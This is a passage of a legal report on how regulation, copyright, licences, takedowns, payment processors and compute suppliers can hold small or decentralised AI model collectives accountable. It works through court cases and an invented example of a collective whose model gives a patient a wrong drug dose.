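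Smaller frontier developers in California still have to publish a short transparency report with each new model. It must include the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

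The contact requirement would be useful against an anonymous group, although an unmonitored email address might technically satisfy it. But SB 53's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so the statute sets no fine for a smaller group that ignores its duties. In New York, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

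Neither state was mainly concerned with injuries like the patient's. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from specific causes, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. If a chatbot told thousands of people the wrong dose in separate conversations, the harm might not qualify, however serious it was in total.

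California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, taking advice from the open-source community and others. Lowering the compute threshold would affect collectives sooner than lowering the revenue limit, because they currently fall outside the law altogether.

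### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption, but it has not overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act. However, a president cannot repeal a state statute by order.

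In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would override certain state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would also override state laws but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the Congress that takes office in January may want different terms.

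If a federal law displaced the two state laws, little would change for today's collectives, which are far too small for those laws to cover. It would matter more to the patient whether the federal law also displaced ordinary negligence claims. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the House draft as barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would probably leave the claim against B intact, because the general duty to take reasonable care applies to drivers and doctors as well as developers. A bill that barred every state-law claim arising from an AI model would block the claim.

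## Using copyright and licences for and against collectives

Copyright law applies to small collectives as much as to large companies, whatever Congress does about state AI laws. A collective can use it to control what others do with its work by licensing copying only on certain terms. Writers, photographers and musicians can use the same law against a collective that copied their work to train a model. In either case, a court has to establish who owns the work and who copied it, which is hard when forty people built something together.

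Courts have heard hardly any disputes over model licences. The best evidence on enforcement comes from free software, whose developers have been taking companies to court for about twenty years.

### Broken promise or infringement?

Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that wrote free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer, a commercial rival, copied some of its files into his own product without the authors' names and copyright notices, which the project's licence required him to keep. The trial judge thought Katzer had at most broken a contract, but in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) a federal appeals court disagreed. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, so the court treated those terms as conditions of the permission, which meant that copying without meeting them infringed copyright.

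The difference between contract and copyright remedies matters to a group that gives its work away. Contract damages normally compensate for lost money, and a free download has no price. A copyright owner can ask a judge to stop the copying and, if the work was registered in time, can claim a sum set by statute without proving any loss. Katzer eventually agreed to pay $100,000 to settle.

This reasoning has a limit that will cause trouble for AI licences. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term concerns something copyright controls, such as copying or distribution. Blizzard's rule against using bots in its game *World of Warcraft* was just a contractual promise, so breaking it did not infringe copyright.

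### Whose code is it?

Christoph Hellwig, one of thousands of people who have written parts of Linux, had a harder task than Jacobsen, whose opponent had copied whole files from one project. In 2015, Hellwig sued the software company VMware in Hamburg, alleging that it had combined Linux code with its own product without releasing the result as the licence required. That licence, the GNU General Public License version 2 (GPLv2), makes anyone who distributes the software offer its source code too.

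Hellwig pointed to the public change history, which records who altered each line. The regional court dismissed his claim in 2016 because he had not identified which of his own contributions were in VMware's product or shown that they were creative enough for copyright. It was not the judges' job to search the history for him. The appeal court agreed in 2019, and Hellwig did not pursue the case further. Neither court decided whether VMware had broken the licence.

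A better-prepared developer might have won, since the records existed. The problem is more fundamental for model weights, because almost every training step changes almost every number in the file, so no contributor can identify the numbers they wrote. In the Covenant-72B run, the peers even averaged their updates before applying them.

### When one developer enforces alone

Patrick McHardy made companies pay without such help. He had led the core team of netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic, and in the mid-2010s he approached many companies in Germany over breaches of GPLv2. Typically, he got a company to sign a promise to comply or pay a penalty, then looked for another breach and claimed the penalty. Most companies settled quietly, so nobody knows how much he collected.

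McHardy's former colleagues objected that he was enforcing the licence for money instead of compliance. They suspended him from the netfilter core team in 2016, but he kept his copyright. The next year, a large group of Linux developers promised to restore the rights of a first-time violator who fixed the problem within 30 days of being notified. This promise bound only the developers who signed it. McHardy withdrew one claim at a hearing in Cologne in 2018. In 2022, he and the netfilter team reached a court settlement that requires a majority vote of the core team for enforcement on behalf of the project.

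Together, the two German disputes are rather discouraging for collectives. Scattered authorship made it hard for a developer to win a contested case, but it also let one person extract settlements that the rest of the project opposed. In the invented collective, any of the forty people who had written a substantial piece of the code could threaten the firm in the same way. The other thirty-nine could not stop that person unless the collective had agreed on a rule beforehand.

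### Can the recipient enforce the licence?

The authorship problem would disappear if people who receive the software could enforce the licence. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that funded Hellwig's case, is trying to establish this right in California. It bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found software under GPLv2 in it, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026). It asked for the source code, considered Vizio's answers inadequate, and sued as a customer in October 2021. DLA Piper (2026) points out that copyright holders had brought all earlier American cases over this licence.

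The charity mainly argues that buyers are third-party beneficiaries of the licence, meaning people whom a contract between others was intended to benefit. Vizio replied that federal copyright law displaced any such contract claim. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy's docket history, a federal judge rejected this and returned the case to the state court, where Vizio could argue the point again because the federal ruling was not binding there. Vizio lost again in December 2023, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

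The charity also says that Vizio directly offered it the source code through a menu on the television, and that a charity employee accepted through customer support. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* reports that Judge Sandy Leal tentatively agreed in December 2025 that this had created a contract. By February 2026, she had changed her mind and sent both arguments to trial. She found that the parties still disputed when the exchange took place and who made the request, and that the evidence on what the licence was meant to do for buyers was also disputed.

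Leal did rule for Vizio on one point, holding that GPLv2 does not oblige a manufacturer to let customers reinstall modified software or to keep the device working afterwards. The charity replied that it had never asked for a working device, only for the scripts used to install the software, and it called the ruling irrelevant.

The trial was due to run from 10 to 19 August 2026, according to Torque News' *TV Open Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard*. In early December, the Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026". Whether a recipient can enforce GPLv2 therefore remains undecided.

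A win for the charity would help users of AI models only if the model's licence included a promise to them. Covenant-72B's Apache licence, for example, lets a business build the model into a product without releasing any source code. A collective that wants integrators to publish their changes would have to choose a licence that requires it.

### Putting the rights in one place

A project can avoid Hellwig's problem by collecting the rights before any dispute arises. The Free Software Foundation long asked people who contributed to many of its programs to transfer their copyright to it. A single owner can prove ownership with signed agreements instead of reconstructing years of edits, and no individual contributor can then run a campaign like McHardy's.

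Many contributor agreements give the project only a non-exclusive licence, which lets it distribute the code but, in the United States, not sue for infringement. Only the owner of an exclusive right can sue there, and a transfer of ownership requires a signed document. German authors cannot transfer their copyright during their lifetime, so they have to grant exclusive rights of use instead.

The recipient must also be able to own the rights. California lets an unincorporated association hold property in its own name, but in England a trustee would have to hold the copyright for the group. The invented collective could use A as the trustee at almost no cost. A foundation would last longer, whereas if A dies or falls out with the others, the group may have to fight over its own licence.

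Contributors have reason to hesitate before signing a transfer agreement, because whoever owns all the rights can usually release future versions under a different licence. Several companies have used such agreements to make formerly open software less free. A collective can reduce this risk by writing into the agreement that the owner must keep the work open. If a contributor signs under a pseudonym, the agreement is only useful if somebody can later prove who signed it.

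### Licences that restrict what people do with a model

Some model publishers want more than attribution. The BigScience workshop released BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model but forbids certain uses, such as exploiting children or providing "medical advice and medical results interpretation". Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

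The licence is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", an unusually vague party to a contract. The workshop's sign-up list was far longer than its list of traced contributors, so a user who broke the terms could reasonably ask which participant was suing. Enforcement could still be possible, because some participants worked for companies or research institutes that may own their work. Hugging Face, for example, might sue over code its own staff wrote, but it would still have to explain what rights it had in the weights.

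Copyright in a model's weights is doubtful. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a computer-generated picture, and an automatic process sets the weights. Developers can answer that they chose the data, the architecture and the training settings, much as a photographer chooses the lens and the light. But nobody chooses the value of a particular weight, while a photographer usually has some idea of how the picture will look. British law, by contrast, treats the person who made the arrangements for creating computer-generated works as their author, though it is unclear whether a file of weights is a kind of work that this rule covers.

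No court appears to have decided whether copyright protects model weights. Meta asserted copyright in 2023 when it demanded the removal of leaked copies of its LLaMA model, but nobody tested the claim in court.

If copyright doesn't protect a model's weights, the licence is only a contract, which binds only people who accepted it. A firm that downloads the model from the official page has probably accepted the terms, but someone who gets the same file from a friend may not have. Even if copyright does protect the weights, *MDY v. Blizzard* makes it hard to treat a breach of a use restriction, such as a ban on giving medical advice, as infringement, because copyright doesn't control that activity. The BigScience terms try to deal with this by making the restrictions part of the permission, but an American judge might still treat a breach as a breach of contract only.

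No court appears to have enforced a restriction of this kind. Such restrictions may still deter companies, whose lawyers could refuse to approve a product that plainly violates a licence, but a person running a scam on a private laptop is unlikely to care.

Suppose the invented collective released its model under the BigScience terms. The firm's dosage app arguably gives medical advice, and several people might want to use this against the firm.

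| Claimant (invented example) | Possible claim against the firm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A, for code A wrote | Copyright infringement | The firm could replace A's code and keep the weights |
| The collective | Breach of contract | Identifying the licensor and proving a loss |
| A foundation that owns all the rights | Both | The weights may have no copyright |
| The patient | Breach of contract, as a beneficiary of the medical clause | Showing that the clause was meant to give patients a claim |

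The patient's claim is the most interesting because it would not require proof that the firm had been careless. California courts ask, among other things, whether a motivating purpose of the contracting parties was to benefit the third party. A ban on medical advice plausibly exists to protect patients. But the firm would answer that its own purpose was to get a free model, and that the clause protects the volunteers from blame at least as much as it protects patients. A verdict for the Software Freedom Conservancy would help the patient only a little, since it is far clearer who is meant to benefit from a promise to hand over source code than from a ban on medical advice.

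Another BigScience term might be more useful in practice. It requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. If A published a corrected version, the collective could argue that the firm had to install it in the app.

The restrictions take the model outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which does not allow a licence to exclude particular fields of use. In the EU, a long list of bans could also make it harder to show that the restrictions are proportionate, as the Commission requires for the open-source exemption.

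### The photographer and LAION

An outsider who sues over training data already knows who owns the work but has to find out who copied it. In 2023, Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found many of his pictures in a LAION dataset and asked the association to remove them. LAION answered that it "only maintains a database containing links", according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). Kneschke sued in Hamburg for an injunction.

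The dataset, LAION-5B, consists of 5.85 billion links, each paired with a description, but LAION had to download the pictures to make it. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION took web addresses from an existing American dataset, downloaded each picture and used software to check whether it matched its description. It dropped the poor matches and kept the addresses of the rest. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded a preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from an agency whose website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

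German law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. Anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. Research organisations with non-commercial aims may copy for scientific research even if the owner objects.

The regional court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024 under the research exception. It did not have to rule on the general exception, as Bird & Bird's *Long awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg* explains. The appeal court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025 and held that both exceptions protected LAION. It treated the agency's ban as Kneschke's own, but found he had not shown that a machine could have understood a sentence in ordinary language in 2021. Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright Judicial Landscape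 in Germany* (2026) explains that software must be able to interpret the objection automatically, not just capture its text. An owner who wrote the same sentence today would have a better argument, because language models can now interpret it.

On the research exception, the judges considered building the dataset to be applied research in itself, even though companies could also use the result. According to the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), no private company had a decisive influence on the association. A collective that takes most of its money from one AI company should be careful about relying on this exception, particularly if that company gets the data first.

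Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, which left the question of whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that Koch also raised the possibility of asking the EU's Court of Justice, since the German exceptions come from an EU directive.

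LAION's side of that argument is stronger because it made the comparison billions of times and could not have built the dataset otherwise. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the court as ready to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision, which may be a list of questions instead of a judgment.

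### What registration did for LAION

Kneschke could sue LAION by name, and the association could defend itself through three levels of court without any volunteer becoming a defendant. Its registered purpose, promoting research and education, also fitted the research exception. An informal group would first have to persuade a judge that it was an organisation. If B had downloaded the pictures for the invented collective, Kneschke would probably have had to sue B. The exception also covers individual researchers with non-commercial aims, so B might still have won, but B would have had to pay for the defence.

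The result affects more than German associations, because the EU AI Act requires a copyright policy that respects owners' reservations. If the appeal court is right, a collective can comply by following machine-readable signals. If reservations written in ordinary sentences also count, it would have to read the terms of every website it copies from, or build software to do so.

### The writers and EleutherAI

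At the end of 2020, when EleutherAI was still a Discord group, its volunteers released The Pile, a training dataset of more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. One source, Books3, contained the full text of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. Hosts later took Books3 down. Unlike LAION, which published links, EleutherAI distributed the works themselves.

In October 2023, the former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee and other religious writers sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and the EleutherAI Institute in New York. According to Knowing Machines' *Huckabee v. Meta*, they argued that the companies had trained models on their books through the Books3 dataset, and that the models themselves were infringing works because they could not function without it.

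The claim against EleutherAI ended before any judge ruled on it, so it did not settle whether a collective may publish such a dataset. BakerHostetler's *Huckabee v. Bloomberg* reports that the writers dropped the claim without prejudice, keeping the right to sue again. They continued against Bloomberg in New York, while the claims against Meta and Microsoft moved to California. Several plaintiffs there, including Huckabee, permanently withdrew their claims against Meta, according to Akin Gump's *Further Consolidation of Meta Copyright Cases in California* (2024).

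The case shows that registering an organisation can attract a claim. The writers sued the institute within a year of its creation but did not sue the volunteers, even though the paper on The Pile names its authors. But the institute did not exist when the group released the dataset, and a new organisation does not normally owe compensation for what its founders did earlier. The writers would have had to show that the institute had taken over the group's liabilities or had itself copied or distributed the books.

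The sums can be ruinous. American law usually sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work that its owner registered in time. If B had put 1,000 such books into the invented collective's training data, the minimum would be:

1,000 × $750 = $750,000.

That is more than four times the group's donations, and a claimant would not need to show that B knew the copying was unlawful. B's best defence would be fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, two federal judges in San Francisco accepted this defence for training language models on books. One of them, William Alsup, refused to extend it to a permanent library of pirated books that Anthropic kept, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. A collective that publishes the full text of pirated books for anyone to download seems in a worse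 position than a company that only trained on them.

European law may be moving the same way. In November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion on a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he thought the general mining exception normally covers training, but not when developers take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The opinion does not bind the court, but the judges often follow such opinions.

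### Does a model contain its training data?

Even a collective that copied lawfully during training could infringe copyright by sharing the finished weights if they contain copies of protected works. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions on whether weights contain such copies, within a week of each other in November 2025.

GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters, brought the Munich case and showed that OpenAI's models would reproduce song lyrics in response to simple prompts. On 11 November, the regional court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in the weights was a reproduction. According to the summary of the judgment in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a legal database, the general mining exception covers copies made to prepare training data but not those made in the training itself. The court also held OpenAI liable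 for the output, because users had needed only simple prompts to produce it.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, Getty had withdrawn its claim about the training, but it still argued that bringing the model into Britain was unlawful because the weights were an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she rejected the claim on 4 November because the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). She considered it irrelevant that the developers had copied photographs while developing the model.

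The difference is partly due to the evidence. GEMA could extract the lyrics from the model almost word for word, so the weights must represent them somehow. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy from the moment it was made, so its case did not depend on extracting its photographs. The judges also disagreed on the law. The Munich court considered it enough that a user could make the work perceptible again with a prompt, even though no part of the file looks like a lyric.

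American judges have so far been closer to the London court's view on models that do not reproduce a work. In 2023, Chhabria, the judge in the Lido case, called it "nonsensical" to argue that Meta's models were themselves infringing versions of the books they were trained on.

Neither European ruling is final. The Munich judgment is under appeal at the city's higher regional court, and the database lists no decision. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, and Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal will consider whether a model can be an infringing copy. If the EU's Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's view of the mining exception, that would override the Munich court's narrower reading. A collective might still be liable for distributing memorised lyrics, because the exception permits copying for analysis but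 not publication.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, C would have copied every memorised work by uploading the invented model, and everyone who downloaded it would have made another copy. Under the London court's reasoning, the upload would not infringe any copyright. Open weights are also easier to sue over, since a songwriter can download the file and try thousands of prompts without asking anyone. OpenAI can add a filter that stops ChatGPT from printing the lyrics, but a collective cannot add one to copies people have already downloaded.

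A collective also cannot rely on having trained its model in another country. On 31 July 2026, in a case about a music generator, the Munich court ordered the defendant to stop copying certain songs for training in the United States (LG München I, 2026). Each breach is punishable by a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention.

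## Acting on hosts, funders and businesses that use the model

The threat of a court fine does not work against a maintainer nobody can find, and it achieves little against one who has no money. The claimant can still turn to the companies that host the model, process its payments or donations, supply computing power or grants, or build it into their products. These companies usually have an address and a lawyer. But most have done nothing unlawful, so the claimant often has to rely on the companies' own rules or caution.

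### Asking the host to remove a file

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives copyright owners a quick way to seek removal of infringing files. The owner sends the host a signed notice identifying the work and the file. A host that removes the file promptly does not owe damages for its user's upload if it did not already know about the infringement and did not profit directly from infringement it could control. The host must also close the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate cases, but it does not have to search for infringing files itself.

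The uploader can object with a counter-notice. The host then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues. In the counter-notice, the uploader must give their name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, so a pseudonymous maintainer must reveal their identity to file one.

The Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for publishers and other copyright owners, found about 150 of its members' titles in Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 pirated books. After it complained, The Eye, the archive that stored the main copy, took the dataset down in the summer of 2023. The books came as a single download, so The Eye removed all of them. Hugging Face later marked its own Books3 page as defunct because of reported copyright infringement. By the time The Eye acted, the dataset had been public for almost three years, companies had trained models on it, and copies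 remained on file-sharing networks.

The patient in the invented example cannot use this procedure, because a wrong dose does not infringe copyright. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act could also block a damages claim against the host, because it generally prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. No court appears to have decided whether model weights are information of this kind, but a host would have a good argument that they are.

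Section 230 does not protect a host from federal criminal charges, intellectual property claims, or claims over content the host helped to create. The last exception could apply if the host runs the model on its own servers and sells the answers, as some do. A patient who got a wrong dose from such a service would have a better claim against the host than one whose app used a downloaded copy.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content. Anyone can send a host a notice explaining why a file is illegal, and the host must decide promptly and give the uploader reasons if it removes the file. A host can lose its immunity by ignoring a notice, but only if a careful host could have recognised the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Illegality is easy to recognise when somebody advertises a model for making child abuse images, but much harder with a general text model that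 sometimes gives a wrong drug dose, since a free model can be badly made without being illegal.

The EU hosting immunity also doesn't prevent a court from ordering a host to remove a file, even if the host owes no damages, much as the Ooki DAO judgment required American web hosts to take down pages. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a classified-advertising site could not use the immunity to escape its duties under data-protection law. The case concerned a false advertisement about a woman, but people could try a similar argument if someone used their photographs to build a model of their likeness.

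### LAION's withdrawal of its own dataset

LAION voluntarily withdrew its LAION-5B dataset in December 2023, when a Stanford report by David Thiel identified 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse images. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

LAION published the cleaned version on 30 August 2024, after comparing the dataset with lists from child-protection organisations, including Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. It removed 2,236 links, about one in every 2.6 million, including the 1,008 from Stanford. Researchers lost access to the official dataset for eight months because of these few links. This still seems justified, since anyone who downloaded the linked pictures would have been collecting illegal images.

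LAION could act quickly because it controlled the official copy and had a reputation to protect. It suggested that people who had the old dataset compare it with the new version and delete anything missing from the new version, but it could not make them do so.

### What payment companies made Civitai do

Payment companies can get sites to change their rules without a court order. Civitai, a site where people share image models and pay to generate pictures with them, tightened its rules on 23 April 2025 under pressure from payment processors. It banned content depicting incest, self-harm and some fetishes, and stopped people from earning money from the likenesses of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

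On 22 May 2025, Civitai went further and announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, even innocent ones. *Policy Update* (2025) called the change a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners". Civitai's existing card processor cut it off anyway. From 23 May, users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or the site's currency, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. Tensor.Art, a similar site, later restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also under pressure from payment companies, but said the measure was temporary.

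Civitai attributed the ban partly to new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In the same week, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, sexual images published without consent. The ban that the payment companies obtained was much wider than the act, which doesn't cover harmless pictures of celebrities or the models that make images.

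Payment companies can usually drop a customer whose business breaks their rules without a court order, because their contracts allow it. They can also usually refuse a claimant's request to act, unless a court has ordered them to freeze or hand over money. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a federal appeals court held that card companies were not liable for processing payments to websites accused of selling stolen photographs.

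### What model creators think of the rules

Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 people who have to follow rules like Civitai's to learn how they view those rules. All lived in the United States, and 17 made models as a hobby alongside another job. In Zoom interviews of 75 to 90 minutes, participants read a guideline based on Civitai's safety rules and discussed how they would apply it to their own work.

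Twelve of the 19 participants agreed that platforms must take decisive action against models that could cause serious harm. Not all of the other seven rejected that aim, but they disliked strict policies. They also doubted that they themselves could guarantee a safe model, because they had built on other people's models without knowing exactly what went into them and could not control what users did afterward. One participant, who made football memes, thought a ban on depicting real people would block harmless jokes.

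The participants often took the rules of their own private communities more seriously. Those rules mainly protected members from having their models copied without credit, and did not strictly forbid explicit models unless they harmed a member. This is a reason to be cautious about bans on public sites, because they could push more creators into private groups, where a platform's moderators are less likely to see their models.

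The sample is small and excludes creators of language models, and interviewees may present themselves as more responsible than they are. The complaint about vague guidelines is still persuasive, because several participants wanted platforms to provide examples of acceptable training images and a practical way to test a model before release, which a regulator would also want.

### Where the deleted models went

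Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after its May announcement. More than 5,000 of them soon reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hundreds of people had organised the reuploads on Discord, where some shared software for moving models in batches. They gave the files generic names such as "Test model", then built a separate website where visitors could find the new copy of a deleted model by entering its original name or hash.

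It is debatable whether Hugging Face's own rules required it to remove the models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) treats such models as violations of the company's ban on sexual content made without consent. But 404 Media points out that the policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people, and that a model of Vladimir Putin could be used for satire. Still, the vast majority of the models depicted women, and 404 Media had earlier shown that people were using such models to make sexual images.

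Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, measured how models move between sites. They collected 23,947 image models from eight hosting or archive sites, covering October 2022 to May 2026, and counted each version and copy separately. Each was openly advertised as offering something that at least one major site prohibited or restricted. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change, a large batch of its models appeared on CivArchive, a site that publishes no content policy. Nearly 12% of the models in the study remained available after a ban on their original site.

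The number of new models labelled harmful on Civitai itself barely changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May. But many of them would not be illegal, because the study's categories range from child abuse to unauthorised cartoon characters. The study also used an AI classifier to sort the models, and about 12% of those it labelled harmful in a test sample were mislabelled.

The study also offers some encouraging evidence for enforcement. CivArchive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, and its main archive is Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to only 424 Hugging Face accounts. If some of the files are unlawful, a claimant could ask one identifiable company to deal with a few hundred accounts. Hugging Face could also search for the hashes of files that another site has removed, although a tiny change to a file would defeat this.

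File-sharing networks are harder to act on because there may be no host to ask to remove a model. In a BitTorrent network, people download pieces of a file from one another and pass them on, so removing a web page that lists the file makes it harder to find but leaves the copies in place. Similarly, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that Civitai's ban did not affect models people had already downloaded.

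### When funding or supplying a project creates liability

A company that supplies a wrongdoer is not liable merely because it could have stopped supplying them. The US Supreme Court has applied this principle three times since 2023, most recently in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026.

Over about two years, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices about connections used to pirate music. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. In an opinion published by FindLaw, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling that Cox had contributed to the piracy. A provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. The claimant can prove that intent by showing that the provider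 encouraged infringement or that the service had no substantial lawful use.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the Cox decision seems to reject a test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it could be enough for liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. Mondaq's *Cox Communications Inc v Sony Music Entertainment* quotes her warning that a provider could now knowingly sell a connection to a site containing nothing but pirated works.

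Sotomayor would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, based on the two earlier cases. The test in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the terrorism case against social media companies, was whether a platform had consciously taken part in a wrongful act to help it succeed. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), gun makers whose weapons reached Mexican cartels through dealers had not treated unlawful buyers differently from lawful ones, and knowing in general that some dealers broke the law did not make them liable. The law firm MSK notes that Sotomayor thought Sony had shown at most that Cox was "indifferent" to piracy.

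*Cox* may also weaken the DMCA procedure, since a host that ignores a notice now has less reason to fear a claim for contributing to infringement. A host would be unwise to rely on this, because unlike an internet provider it stores the file and can delete it, and because copyright owners can still sue a business that profits directly from infringement it can supervise. *Cox* does not affect the EU rules.

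These decisions make most donors and suppliers fairly safe. A foundation that gives $50,000 toward a general text model does not become an accomplice merely because it expects a few people to misuse it. A foundation that pays the same amount for a model designed to write phishing emails, and wants the fraud to succeed, has no such protection. Cloud companies are similarly safe when they rent GPUs to everyone on the same terms, because that is ordinary business. An employee who arranges extra GPUs for a customer after learning that the customer is training the phishing model is going beyond ordinary business.

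The three rulings interpret federal statutes, so they do not directly govern the patient's claim under California law. California courts can hold someone liable for substantially helping another person commit a civil wrong, but only if the helper actually knew about the wrong. A donor who paid for the release after reading three reports of dangerous doses might be liable, while one who had never heard of the problem would not be. If a funder chose the training data or approved the release, the patient could make the simpler argument that the funder itself was careless.

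Under English law, a helper's liability also depends on how much the help mattered. In *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd UK* (2015), a British charity had raised £1,730 for a campaign in which activists from a related American group allegedly damaged a fish farmer's cages. The UK Supreme Court held that the charity was not jointly liable because its contribution had been minimal. On that reasoning, a person who gave an AI collective £20 would be unlikely to be liable, but a donor who paid for the whole training run would be at greater risk.

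### Cutting off computing power

A supplier can stop serving a customer long before anyone proves the supplier liable. In December 2023, OctoML was generating the images that Civitai users requested. Its executives had said that some of the material "could be categorized as child pornography", and 404 Media published an investigation. OctoML first added a filter, which Civitai said would probably block safe images too, and then stopped working with Civitai, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Civitai had found a potential replacement by that Saturday.

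In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers how suppliers could detect a training run they ought to question. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari thinks identity checks on large customers would also be possible soon. But a customer can spread the work over several companies, and billing records don't cover machines that people own themselves.

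Permissionless training makes this worse. Even if Cloudflare had closed the storage accounts used in the Covenant-72B run, the organisers might have moved to another service. Kryś and colleagues write that people building decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem and have no clear solution. Kryś and colleagues also think computing power will remain a useful point of control, because running a powerful open model for many users still requires specialised hardware, most of it in large data centres.

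That argument does not help much with a small model. At half a byte per number, a common level of compression, the invented model would take up:

8 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes = 4 gigabytes.

It would fit on an ordinary laptop, so a cloud company could not stop people from using it.

### Going to the business that uses the model

The integrator most directly controls the copy of the model that harms its customers. It can switch off a feature or replace a faulty model in its own product without anyone having to trace the original maintainers. It also has a strong reason to do so, since it can be liable for a defective product even if the fault came from free software. Continuing to sell the product after a clear warning could be evidence of carelessness.

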